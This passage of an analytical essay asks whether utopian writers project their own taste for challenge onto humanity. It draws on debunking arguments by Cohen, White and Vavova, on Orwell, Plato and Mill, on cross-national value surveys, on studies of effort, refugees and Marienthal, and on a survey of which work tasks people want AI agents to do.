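The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a firm egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) imagines identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has already learned to answer the other's arguments. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this realisation should make it harder for both of them to keep their beliefs.

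Cohen had the same worry about his own philosophy. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting. At Oxford he learned to distinguish statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from those whose truth depends on more. Most of his contemporaries who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction. Cohen still accepted it after working hard through the arguments, but he suspected that he did so because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

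Cohen's principle is that you lack good reason to hold a belief rather than a rival one if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival. He adds that it is irrational to hold a belief when you know you lack good reason for it, and that many people, on reflection, will find their grounds no better than those of people with a different upbringing. It seems to follow that a great many religious and political convictions are irrational. Cohen isn't sure the argument is sound, because we don't normally consider such convictions irrational, but he can't easily find the mistake. The principle doesn't count against beliefs with plainly better grounds, such as the belief of someone who learned as a child that the earth is round and later meets a person who learned that it is flat.

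Suppose twin sisters each write a book about utopia. One has a secure university post and argues that humanity needs hard problems, while the other cleans offices at night and argues that humanity needs a rest. Each admits that in her sister's place she would have written her sister's book. By Cohen's principle, neither should keep claiming to speak for humanity until she has better grounds than her sister, such as answers from many other people.

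White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a case in which explaining a belief does not discredit it. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White traces Cohen's worry to a demand for some reason, independent of our own reasoning, to think that we have reached the truth. White rejects this demand because it leads to scepticism about nearly everything. He thinks learning about a belief's origins is troubling only because it alerts us to disagreement. If he is right, critics gain little by investigating Yudkowsky's childhood, because the readers who asked to live in the Culture had already given Yudkowsky whatever reason for doubt there was.

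Vavova disagrees with White, because a suspicious cause can matter even when nobody dissents. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, unanimity is no comfort. In her main example, you take part in an experiment, watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the lucky half. Suppose the data justify 90 per cent confidence if you read them properly, but you should be only 50 per cent confident if the video primed you. Taking the two cases as equally likely, your confidence should now be

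0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

You have lost some confidence, but you have no reason to conclude that pet therapy fails.

Vavova defends the Good Independent Reason Principle. It says that if you have good reason to think you are mistaken, and this reason doesn't depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it, you must revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. She rejects the No Independent Reason Principle, which would also require revision whenever you lack independent reason to think you are right. The possibility that you are a brain in a vat, without evidence that it is likely, is no reason to doubt that your furniture exists.

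Utopian writers have independent evidence of a likely mistake about other people. The students Krueger and Clement tested overestimated how many people shared their answers, even after a warning. Vavova notes that you can't correct for an influence without knowing which way it pushed you, but here we know the direction. Writers who conclude from their own feelings that most people want real problems should lower their estimate, as should critics who conclude the same way that most people want relief, though neither can tell from this by how much. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origins is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He thinks such a discovery can still be a reason to look further, which for utopian writers would mean asking other people what they want.

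### Wanting something and claiming that humanity wants it

Cohen, White and Vavova mainly discuss beliefs, which can be true or false. The laboratory supervisor's preference for hard problems, like a liking for coriander, is neither. Cohen finds it less unsettling that our past shapes our feelings than that it shapes our beliefs.

Cohen takes a case on the border between the two from the philosopher Brian Barry. Two people see the same play and agree about its merits and faults, but they weigh these differently and so disagree about how good it is. Barry thinks both can reasonably keep their opinions. Cohen replies that if they attribute the difference entirely to their backgrounds, it is peculiar for them to go on disagreeing. But if they had said only that one of them enjoyed the play and the other didn't, they would have had nothing to disagree about, and their backgrounds would have given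 no reason to doubt either report.

The same is true of difficulty. Someone who says "I want real problems left to me" is reporting a preference, but "humanity wants real problems left to it" is a claim about several billion people. That claim can be false, so Vavova's principle applies to it directly. The supervisor's salary and education may make her a poor judge of what humanity wants, but they don't make her own wishes count any less.

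Some writers make a bolder claim, that a life with real problems is better even for people who would rather not have them. To debunk that claim, a critic has to assume there are facts about value that the writer could get wrong. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, roughly the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them. If Yudkowsky means literally that we have only our own preferences to build the future from, a debunker has little to attack. But he then can't tell a reader who would be happy in the Culture that they are blind to the value of difficulty, unless that reader would come to want difficulty on reflection.

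The cause of a preference can still matter to the person who has it. The supervisor might discover that she wants hard problems only because she wrongly believes that idle people die young. Or she might learn that an employer cultivated the taste to get more work out of her, and decide that she no longer wants to be that sort of person. Hanson took this attitude to his own tastes. But the decision is hers, and an outsider who disregards her vote because comfort shaped it would also have to disregard the box-packer's because tiredness shaped his. Cohen considers the proposal that people drop every conviction with a suspect origin, and replies that life might become bland and directionless. Dropping every preference that has a cause would be worse, because someone who did so would not even want to recover from an illness.

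Preferences also depend on a person's role in a way that beliefs don't. According to *Jerry Cohen an appreciation*, by the philosopher Michael Rosen, Cohen argued in an early paper that it is inconsistent to say "I believe this as a father". Being a father may help to explain the belief but can't justify it. But a nurse can sensibly say that as a nurse she would miss being needed, and that as a patient she would want the cure today. Her job and her illness explain these wishes, but she can decide which matters more without dismissing either as a mistake.

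### The man with toothache

George Orwell explained what is wrong with utopias by pointing to the hardship that makes people wish for relief. In *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943), published in the weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman, he compared nearly all inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. They take something that is valuable because it is temporary and try to make it last for ever. Orwell observed that people in pre-industrial societies pictured heaven as endless rest on streets of gold because most of them were overworked and poor. The Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, are convincingly happy at dinner because for once they have enough to eat.

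A defender of restraint can turn this into a debunking argument. The man with toothache believes that a painless life would be a happy one. He would believe this while his tooth hurt whether or not it was true, so his picture of utopia is poor evidence of what he would enjoy after ten painless years. But the comparison does not discredit his wish to be rid of the toothache. Orwell was writing in the middle of a world war, when soldiers were bleeding to death in the snow and homeless children were searching ruined cities for food, and he called making such things impossible a good objective.

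Orwell's case against painless utopias rests mainly on how dull they are to read about. He asked who would not be sick of endless feasting, hunting and love-making within a few weeks, and whether anyone wanted to live in the hygienic future of H. G. Wells. But a contented household can be a very pleasant place to live even though it makes a poor novel. A writer's boredom can also shape his idea of happiness. A man with nothing to do may think that happiness means having something to do, and if he writes a utopia, he will fill it with obstacles. James was in roughly this position at Chautauqua.

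The sufferer can answer that he knows something the comfortable writer doesn't. White's memory of the name Owen both caused his belief and gave him a good reason for it, and a toothache does the same for the belief that toothache is bad. Nobody is better placed than the person in pain to learn how bad it is, so this cause is not off track. A writer who has always had enough to eat may describe hunger as an obstacle that gives shape to a life without knowing what he has left out.

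The sufferer doesn't know how he will feel once he has been well for years, and the comfortable writer may know more about that. Cohen considers a similar defence of people who keep the beliefs they were raised with, namely that they understand the case for those beliefs more deeply than outsiders do. He replies that they can be fairly sure the other side understands its own case just as deeply. Likewise, a researcher who knows from her own work how absorbing a disease can be as a problem should assume that the patients know a good deal about it that she doesn't.

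### Judges who have known both lives

An old proposal is to let people who have known both lives decide. In Book IX of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare a lover of wisdom, a lover of honour and a lover of money, each of whom calls his own life the most pleasant. Socrates says that a good judge needs experience, intelligence and skill in argument. The philosopher has experienced the pleasures of gain since childhood and also knows those of honour, whereas the lover of money need not have experienced the pleasure of understanding. Socrates therefore accepts the philosopher's verdict that the philosopher's own life is the most pleasant.

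Plato also anticipated the toothache example. Socrates remarks a little later that sick people say nothing is more pleasant than health, although they didn't notice this while they were well. He thinks they mistake the end of pain for real pleasure, like people who have never seen white and so contrast black with grey.

John Stuart Mill turned Plato's idea into a general test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill was confident that they would choose a life that used their higher faculties, even if it brought more discontent. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

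By Mill's test, a writer who has always been secure can't judge whether a secure life is better than an insecure one, and neither can a sufferer who has never been secure. But the sufferer can still report that he is in pain and wants it to stop, because that takes no knowledge of a secure life.

Finding people who have experienced both doesn't solve the problem, because their tastes affect how they experience each. Plato's philosopher has handled money but never cared much about it, so he may not know what the lover of money feels when a deal goes through. A woman who loves puzzles and is bored by a month at the seaside has not learned what that month is like for someone who loves rest.

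Mill makes this harder to correct by explaining away people who choose the lower pleasure. He admits that many who once enjoyed higher pleasures sink into indolence as they grow older, but says they had already lost the capacity for anything better. This must sometimes be true. But suppose that 200 people have lived both a hard, absorbing life and an easy one, and are evenly split on which was better. An examiner disqualifies 60 of the 100 who prefer ease, because they have supposedly lost their appetite for effort, and 10 of the 100 who prefer difficulty. That leaves 130 judges, of whom 90, or 69 per cent, prefer difficulty. The examiner has turned a tie into a clear majority without learning anything about either life. A critic could produce a majority for ease in the same way, by disqualifying everyone whose parents taught them to feel guilty about resting.

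Something similar may have happened among philosophers. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in shows that pleasure isn't all that matters. Kahane cites Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, but few of them reach graduate school, let alone the profession. Yudkowsky wants to protect something close to the wish for real achievement over the mere feeling of it. Agreement among professional philosophers therefore supports him less than one would expect from their number.

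Mill knew that people mistake the effects of upbringing for insight. *The Origin of Belief*, an article from the London School of Economics, quotes his complaint that it never troubles a certain kind of believer that "mere accident has decided" his creed. Accident also helps to decide who can serve as one of Mill's judges. People who worked their way out of poverty can serve because they have known both hardship and security. Those who worked as hard and stayed poor can't, because they have known only hardship. Excluding them leaves out people whose effort failed, so the judges will tend to think too well of struggle.

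The panel would be fairer if its members had gained or lost security by chance and were admitted regardless of their verdicts. It still couldn't include anyone who had lived alongside a superintelligence that solves every problem. If 69 per cent of such a panel preferred difficulty, the other 31 per cent would also have tried both lives. Mill would let the majority decide which life is more desirable, but that is no reason to think the minority is wrong about which life suits them.

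## What people across the world choose

Nobody has lived beside a superintelligence, but psychologists and economists have asked tens of thousands of people what they value, what kind of life they would choose and how effort feels to them. The results have different implications for challenge, agency and being needed.

### Values in 63 nations

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised a survey in which people rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives. They give −1 to a value they oppose, 0 to one they consider unimportant, and up to 7 to one "of supreme importance". In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) sorted 45 of these values into ten types and compared the answers from 63 nations. Two of the types nearly match the distinction between challenge and agency. Stimulation means "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life", while self-direction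 means thinking and acting independently.

Schwartz and Bardi used three sets of samples. The most important came from 13 nations and was roughly representative of adults there, although the Chinese sample was 208 Shanghai factory workers and the South African one was employed white people. The other two sets covered about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. Because people in some countries use high numbers more freely, the researchers shifted each sample's ratings to centre on 4. The table shows the six value types that matter most here, with each one's average rating and its rank among all ten.

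| Value type | What it covers | 13 national samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often sees | 4.72 (1st) | 4.68 (1st) | 4.59 (1st) |
| Self-direction | Choosing, creating, exploring | 4.42 (joint 2nd) | 4.45 (2nd) | 4.58 (2nd) |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 (4th) | 4.25 (4th) | 3.99 (5th) |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 (6th) | 3.85 (6th) | 4.02 (4th) |
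| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 (7th) | 3.41 (7th) | 3.82 (7th) |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | 3.08 (8th) | 2.92 (9th) | 3.43 (8th) |

At face value, these figures support the critics on challenge and the defenders on agency. In the national samples, self-direction scored 1.34 points higher than stimulation. That gap is more than three times the standard deviation of the national averages for stimulation (0.39), so the order is unlikely to depend on which countries took part.

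But stimulation is a rough measure of love of challenge. It consists of the values "daring", "a varied life" and "an exciting life", which a mathematician who has happily spent ten years on one theorem might not rate highly. The mathematician would care about curiosity and creativity, but these count towards self-direction. The low rank of stimulation therefore understates how many people like hard problems, and some of the enthusiasm for self-direction may have little to do with agency.

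In the national samples, pleasure ranked seventh, only one place above stimulation. These ranks are weak evidence that people care little for challenge, because the same reasoning would imply that they care little for pleasure, which is hard to believe. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach the values that keep groups cooperative and productive. Parents have little reason to tell their children to seek thrills or enjoyment, since these mostly benefit the child. A question about guiding principles therefore partly measures what people admire. Someone who would hate to give up her Sunday football may still not consider excitement a guiding principle.

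Benevolence ranks first, which favours relief if it favours either side. The values in this type are being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible, and a mother with all these virtues wants her sick son to recover whoever cures him. She may also want to be the one who nurses him, but the survey didn't measure that, so the ranking gives defenders little evidence that people need to be needed.

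The order was much the same almost everywhere, with an average correlation of 0.92 between one nation's ratings and those of the other representative samples. The clearest exceptions were the black African teachers and students, who put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people in large, crowded households need strict rules to get along, and that children there have too little privacy to develop plans of their own. They also warn that rating abstract principles on a numerical scale doesn't suit everyone. In six samples, including some from Nigeria and Uganda, the answers didn't distinguish several of the value types. The claim that people value agency highly is therefore well supported for most of the nations in the survey, but the evidence is weaker for sub-Saharan Africa,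 where well over a billion people live.

Affluence doesn't explain the whole pattern. Singapore was already prosperous in the early 1990s, yet teachers there ranked self-direction fifth and rated it 3.97, compared with an average of 4.45 among teachers worldwide. Students rated stimulation half a point higher than teachers did, and Schwartz and Bardi point out that teachers are older and have more people depending on them, so age or obligations may matter as well. If they explain the difference, people might want more excitement in a world where older people were healthy and had fewer duties, though even the students ranked stimulation eighth.

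### A happy, a meaningful or a rich life

People can rate many values highly without saying which they would give up. Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, asked 3,728 people in nine countries, including India, Germany and Singapore, to choose whether their ideal life would be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. A later Swedish survey, *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, borrowed the study's adjectives for each life. The happy life is pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable. The meaningful life is purposeful, fulfilling, virtuous and dedicated, and the rich life is eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising.

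When people could choose only one of the three lives, between 7 and 17 per cent chose the rich life, depending on the country. According to Scientific American, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent chose the happy life, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent the meaningful one. This may be the critics' best evidence, because the happy life, which is simple, stable and comfortable, was the most popular choice in every country and is close to what the Minds offer in Banks's novels.

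The minority is large, though. Between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent chose the happy life, so 30 to 50 per cent chose something else. An AI that gave everybody that simple, comfortable life would give at least three people in ten their second or third choice.

Oishi's results also count against the idea that only the comfortable want an eventful life. Quartz reports that the psychologically rich life was no more popular in Western or wealthier countries than elsewhere. In Germany, 17 per cent of participants chose it, compared with 16 per cent in Japan, Korea and India, and only 7 per cent in Singapore. India is much poorer than Singapore, so national wealth can't be the main cause. But these figures compare countries, and comfortable Indians could still differ from poor ones.

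None of the three lives exactly matches the goods in the restraint argument. A traveller whose servants deal with every difficulty could have an eventful and surprising life, and the Minds could arrange one for anybody who asked. Choosing the rich life is therefore better evidence of a taste for novelty than of a taste for hard problems. A meaningful life is closer to being needed, since *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, an article on entertainment, describes the outcome of such a life as a contribution to society. But a hermit may find his life purposeful and dedicated even if nobody would miss him. Agency isn't among the options, and people presumably imagined choosing their life rather than having a machine assign it to them.

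The word "happy" is another problem. Someone who expects to be happiest while working on difficult problems could reasonably choose the happy life, despite the adjectives. Choosing happiness over two alternatives also doesn't mean wanting as much of it as possible. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* uses data from many societies to argue that not everyone wants to maximise happiness, and that many societies don't rank it among their highest values. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. If this is right, a critic in a rich Western country who says that ordinary people just want to be happy may be projecting too.

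Oishi and his colleagues found more interest in richness when they asked about regrets. They asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said richer, well above the 7 to 17 per cent who chose a psychologically rich life as their ideal. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but people may notice the value of variety mainly when they look back on a life that had too little of it.

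Pew Research Center (2021) asked adults in 17 advanced economies to describe in their own words what made their lives meaningful. Family, careers and material well-being were among the most common answers. Material well-being was in the top three in nine of the 17 places, and came first in South Korea. Some people mentioned feeling intellectually challenged, but as one of several things they liked about their jobs. Pew also quotes a cybersecurity worker who enjoys seeing his contributions in practice and a teacher who enjoys helping children learn about history. Both seem to value being useful, and neither mentions difficulty.

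An open-ended question avoids suggesting answers, but it misses what people take for granted. Few people would name the freedom to choose their own friends as a source of meaning, though many would protest if they lost it. Pew's results are therefore good evidence that people rarely think of difficulty when they think about meaning, but not evidence of what they would miss if every difficulty disappeared.

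### How effort feels

Defenders might reply that people can enjoy a struggle without saying so in a poll. One way to test this is to ask them right after they have made an effort. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies that did this. In total, 4,670 people carried out 358 tasks, which ranged from sorting sounds on a computer to flying a simulated mission and operating on real patients. Afterwards they filled in NASA's workload questionnaire, rating how hard they had needed to work and, separately, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt.

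The more effort a task took, the worse people felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, each additional point of average effort went with 0.85 more points of frustration (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The average frustration score was only 34.6, so participants didn't find most tasks miserable. But if love of challenge were common and strong, we would expect at least some kinds of hard task to feel better than easy ones, and David and her colleagues found none among the kinds they compared.

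They expected education to make a difference, because schools and universities reward mental effort, but found no evidence that it did. This is a problem for critics who think only educated people enjoy effort. However, only 32 tasks involved people with a non-university secondary education, compared with 199 for people with a university education. The confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes ran from −0.33 to 0.61, so the difference could be substantial in either direction.

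Of the 15 factors David and her colleagues tested, only region clearly mattered. Harder tasks were more frustrating even in the Asian studies, but the link between effort and frustration was 0.29 points weaker there than in European studies and 0.49 points weaker than in North American ones. The researchers suggest that long hours of study may accustom Asian students to mental effort, but they also note that words like "effort" and "annoyed" may have different connotations in different languages.

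Two of the other factors relate to agency and being needed. Effort was just as closely linked to frustration when people could decide how to do a task, and when the task had some importance beyond the laboratory. The test of importance was weak, though, because only 22 of the 358 tasks actually affected other people or had real consequences. The researchers grouped these with 148 simulations and training exercises, in which people would know that nobody needed them to succeed.

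Each data point was also an average for a whole group, which could conceal people who enjoy effort. Suppose that for one participant in five, each point of effort reduced frustration by half a point, while for each of the others it raised frustration by about 1.19 points. The average would be

0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1.19 ≈ 0.85,

which is what David and her colleagues found. These figures are invented, but they show that a sizeable minority of effort-lovers could be present in the data. A majority of them would be much harder to hide.

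If effort is unpleasant, it's puzzling that millions of people play chess. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola call this kind of puzzle the effort paradox. In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), they accept that people and other animals tend to avoid effort, but collect evidence that effort can also add value. The same result can be more rewarding if it took more work, as when people value furniture more because they assembled it themselves. They also argue that people sometimes choose an activity because it is hard, as with mountaineers, few of whom would accept a helicopter ride to the summit.

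David and her colleagues think that people play chess despite the effort, because the pleasure of winning or feeling competent outweighs the unpleasantness of thinking hard. People with a high need for cognition may value these rewards more, or win more often. As for the furniture, people may persuade themselves after an unpleasant job that the result was worth it.

If this is correct, much of what looks like love of challenge is really a desire for what overcoming difficulty brings, such as a feeling of competence. This gives critics only limited support, because a machine that chose a chess player's moves would take away that feeling along with the effort. Defenders of restraint can admit that hard thinking is unpleasant and still argue that people need some of it to feel they have mastered something hard. They would then have to explain why the difficulty must come from real problems,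 since people can gain mastery from chess without leaving diseases uncured.

In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argue that David and her colleagues drew their conclusion too soon, because the question about effort measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think about it. This distinction matters a great deal in a dispute about thinking, but it makes the result more relevant to the restraint argument, since the charge against Yudkowsky concerns a taste for difficulty.

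Their other objection, which is more useful to defenders, is that it's unclear whether the 358 tasks included any thinking that people had chosen to start themselves. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that people feel less bad during such effort. Yudkowsky wants people to live by their own strength and pursue their own goals. We may not learn much about how that would feel from studying people who do what a researcher tells them, usually for a fixed payment. David and her colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that freedom within a task made no difference, but choosing a route in a driving simulator is very different from choosing what to do with your life.

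### Work in a refugee camp

Most of these studies involved people who were not destitute, but the economist Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues studied Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), they randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. One group received weekly cash, another received about the same amount for doing a job, and a control group received neither. The job was simple data collection and lasted about two months.

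Employment improved the refugees' psychological well-being much more than cash did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and her colleagues reported that cash alone brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. They also found that the benefits of work went mostly to men. When they offered the work group the chance to continue for a while without pay, 66 per cent were willing.

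This is strong evidence that comfortable professionals aren't the only people who want to work for more than the money. The people in the study had very little in common with a Harvard professor on holiday at Chautauqua. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the result can't be due to happier people seeking out jobs.

But this is poor evidence of a love of challenge. Nobody designed the job to be hard, and refugees who liked it may have enjoyed leaving the shelter in the morning, talking to people, or having an employer who relied on them. The comparison with the cash group rules out income as the main explanation but doesn't distinguish between the others. The refugees also couldn't freely leave the camps or take formal jobs in Bangladesh, so even a simple job may have given them back some control over their days.

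The 66 per cent figure should also be read with care. Those who worked for nothing gave up very little, because the alternative was more empty time in a camp, and a third still declined. Some who accepted may have hoped that the researchers would remember them when paid work became available. The offer was also temporary, and a man who would happily work another week for nothing might refuse to do it for ten years.

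### The unemployed of Marienthal

Almost ninety years earlier, *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, described an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed at the start of the Depression. By the time the researchers arrived, about three-quarters of the village's 478 families depended on unemployment relief. The team collected household budgets, diaries, school essays and records from local clubs, and watched people in the street.

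The villagers did less with their new leisure, though a critic might have expected them to use it as Bertrand Russell hoped people would. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although it had stopped charging for them. Men who had been active in politics lost interest, and when the researchers asked them to write down how they had spent a day, they could remember very little. Walking down the main street, most men stopped at least twice, while most women stopped once or not at all. The women had lost their wages, but they still had homes to run on very little money.

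Yudkowsky predicted that a tired peasant would be less pleased with idleness after two months. Marienthal is the nearest thing to a test of that prediction on a whole village, and the result was largely what he would expect. But the villagers were also poor, and some were hungry. Jahoda and her colleagues sorted families by how they were coping. Those that still made plans for the future averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, with children counted as fractions of an adult, while the most apathetic averaged 19. Poverty could have caused much of the apathy, or apathetic families may have obtained less money.

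The refugee camp and village studies each make up for some of the other's limits. Hussam's cash group shows that money doesn't explain everything, though only over a short period and with small sums. Marienthal covers a longer period, in a village where nearly everybody was out of work, so people had less reason to feel ashamed in front of their neighbours. Jahoda later argued that a job provides much more than income. She listed a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a position in society and regular activity, but not difficulty.

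These studies support the argument for restraint only if the villagers and refugees lacked something a superintelligence couldn't supply. If they lacked structure and company, a choir with fixed rehearsals might be enough, and machines could do all the necessary work. If they lacked a sense that somebody was relying on them, a choir would help only to the extent that its members really needed one another. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same job on the same schedule and telling one of them, truthfully, that nobody would use the results. If both groups benefited equally, being useful would matter less than defenders of restraint suppose.

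### Which of the goods is most widely shared?

Of the three goods, agency has the best evidence. Self-direction came second or joint second in all three sets of samples, and most individual nations followed the same general order. The African results show that this pattern isn't universal, and people who value thinking for themselves may still welcome a great deal of help. Even so, a defender can cite this evidence, rather than Yudkowsky's feelings, to argue that most people would object to a superintelligence running their lives.

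The need to be needed is harder to judge because none of these studies measured it directly. The findings on benevolence show that people care about those close to them, and the Rohingya experiment shows that many very poor people value work apart from its pay. Both fit the idea that humans need to be needed, but both have other explanations. Researchers could ask parents directly whether they would be content if their children were just as happy and healthy but no longer depended on them for anything. Some would miss being needed and others would be relieved, but nobody knows the proportions.

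The critics' case is strongest on challenge. Stimulation ranks near the bottom of people's values, a comfortable life is the most common ideal, and harder tasks tend to feel worse. These measures have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be misleading in the same direction. Love of challenge is therefore probably not what most people put first, but the evidence doesn't show that most people have none of it, since a person can rank excitement eighth among ten values and still want some.

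### From scarcity to abundance

Nearly everyone in these studies lived in a world where money, time and health were limited. A superintelligence would change that, and people tend to want more of what they lack. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that a person gives weight *w* to challenge and 1 − *w* to ease, but that each is worth less to her the more of it she already has. If she has *C* units of challenge and *R* units of ease in her life, one more unit of challenge is worth *w*/*C* to her, and one more unit of ease is worth (1 − *w*)/*R*. She chooses ease if

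(1 − *w*)/*R* > *w*/*C*, which is the same as *w* < *C*/(*C* + *R*).

A cleaner with two jobs, whose life contains four units of challenge for every one of ease, will choose ease if *w*, the weight she puts on challenge, is below 4/5. Her choice therefore rules out only a very strong love of challenge. If a superintelligence gave her nine units of ease for every one of challenge, she would choose ease only if *w* were below 1/10. With a weight of 0.3, she would ask for rest today and for something difficult to do in the solved world, even though her taste hadn't changed.

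In the model, some people's answers are much more informative than others'. A request for ease from someone who already has plenty of it is strong evidence of a low *w*. Hyman Rosen, the commenter who was still content with films and video games after four years of retirement, therefore reveals more about his taste than an exhausted cleaner asking for ease could, though he is only one self-selected man. A request for challenge is equally strong evidence of a high *w* when it comes from someone who is already struggling, so the North Carolina settlers whom James met are awkward for critics.

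The Rohingya refugees don't fit neatly into either group. They were desperately short of money and safety, but they had too much empty time. In that one respect, a camp resembles a future in which machines do all the work. Hussam's results therefore suggest that some people would want an occupation in such a future. The results can't show how many people would still want one if they were also safe, well off and free to travel, because they would then have other ways to fill their days.

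The model also assumes that *w* stays fixed, which may be wrong. David and her colleagues describe an old experiment in which one group of rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for food and another group only once. The first group later put more effort into pressing a lever, a different task. If people likewise learn to value effort because it has brought them rewards, they could lose that taste in a world where machines could immediately provide anything effort could bring. Inglehart's theory that security makes people care more about self-expression suggests the opposite effect. The experiment is weak evidence about humans because each group had only five rats, which couldn't report how they felt, but no study done today could settle which effect would be larger.

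None of this casts doubt on the wish to escape a harm, such as Orwell's toothache. But it is uncertain what a cured patient would want to do with her healthy years. She might want to work on a research problem, tend a quiet garden or look after somebody, and may not know which until she has had time to recover.

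## What people want AI to do for them

General surveys of values can't show how much people would hand over to a machine, because most respondents had no such machine in mind. Since 2025, researchers have asked people about this more directly. But today's AI makes mistakes, belongs to private companies and may threaten people's wages, so people may refuse its help for reasons unrelated to a love of challenge.

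### The Human Agency Scale

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The researchers chose only tasks that people can do on a computer, such as judging the risk of lending to a customer, because AI agents are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with other software. Workers first said how much they enjoyed a task, leaving pay aside, and how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do it. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do so completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

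The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. It was 4 or higher for only 7.1 per cent and 2 or lower for 6.2 per cent, so there were few tasks that workers as a group strongly wanted to automate or to keep. When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, their most common reason was that automation would free up time for higher-value work (69 per cent). Almost half said the task was repetitive or tedious, and a quarter found it stressful or mentally draining. So most of them wanted to swap dull work for better work, which is close to Yudkowsky's wish to remove drudgery and make room for better challenges. But "higher-value" work may be better paid or more prestigious without being harder.

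The 46.1 per cent is less exact than it looks. Shao and her colleagues collected 7,016 ratings, or about eight per task. After they allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, ratings of the same task still had a standard deviation of about 1.12 points, so the standard error of a typical task's average is roughly

1.12 / √8 ≈ 0.4.

A task that averaged 3.2 could easily have averaged 2.8 if eight different workers had rated it. Differences between tasks accounted for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation. Two accountants may therefore disagree sharply about whether to hand the same report to an AI, and an AI that followed the average rating would disappoint one of them.

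The researchers also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how far a task depends on a person:

- **H1:** the AI handles the task alone.
- **H2:** the AI needs minimal human input.
- **H3:** the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the AI needs human input to succeed.
- **H5:** the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

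Workers rated their own tasks on this scale, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks according to what the technology could then do. The two groups chose the same level for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5 per cent, and a lower one for about a quarter. Workers most often chose equal partnership in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editing was the only occupation in which workers most often chose H5, while the experts reserved that level for mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

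Shao and her colleagues treat the workers' ratings as the level of involvement they want, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An editor who hates editing could still answer H5 because she thinks machines edit badly. The gap between workers and experts may therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do. The experts didn't fully agree among themselves, with an agreement score of 0.51, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So the 47.5 per cent is good evidence that workers think they will be needed more than experts think they will, but weak evidence that workers want to be more involved.

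### Four motives for keeping a task

A translator who won't let an AI translate a contract may fear for her income. She may also distrust the AI with the legal terms, want control over the final wording, or simply enjoy translating. A guaranteed salary would address her fear, a long record of faultless translations would address her distrust, and the right to overrule the AI would give her control. If she had all three, enjoyment would be her only remaining reason to do the work herself.

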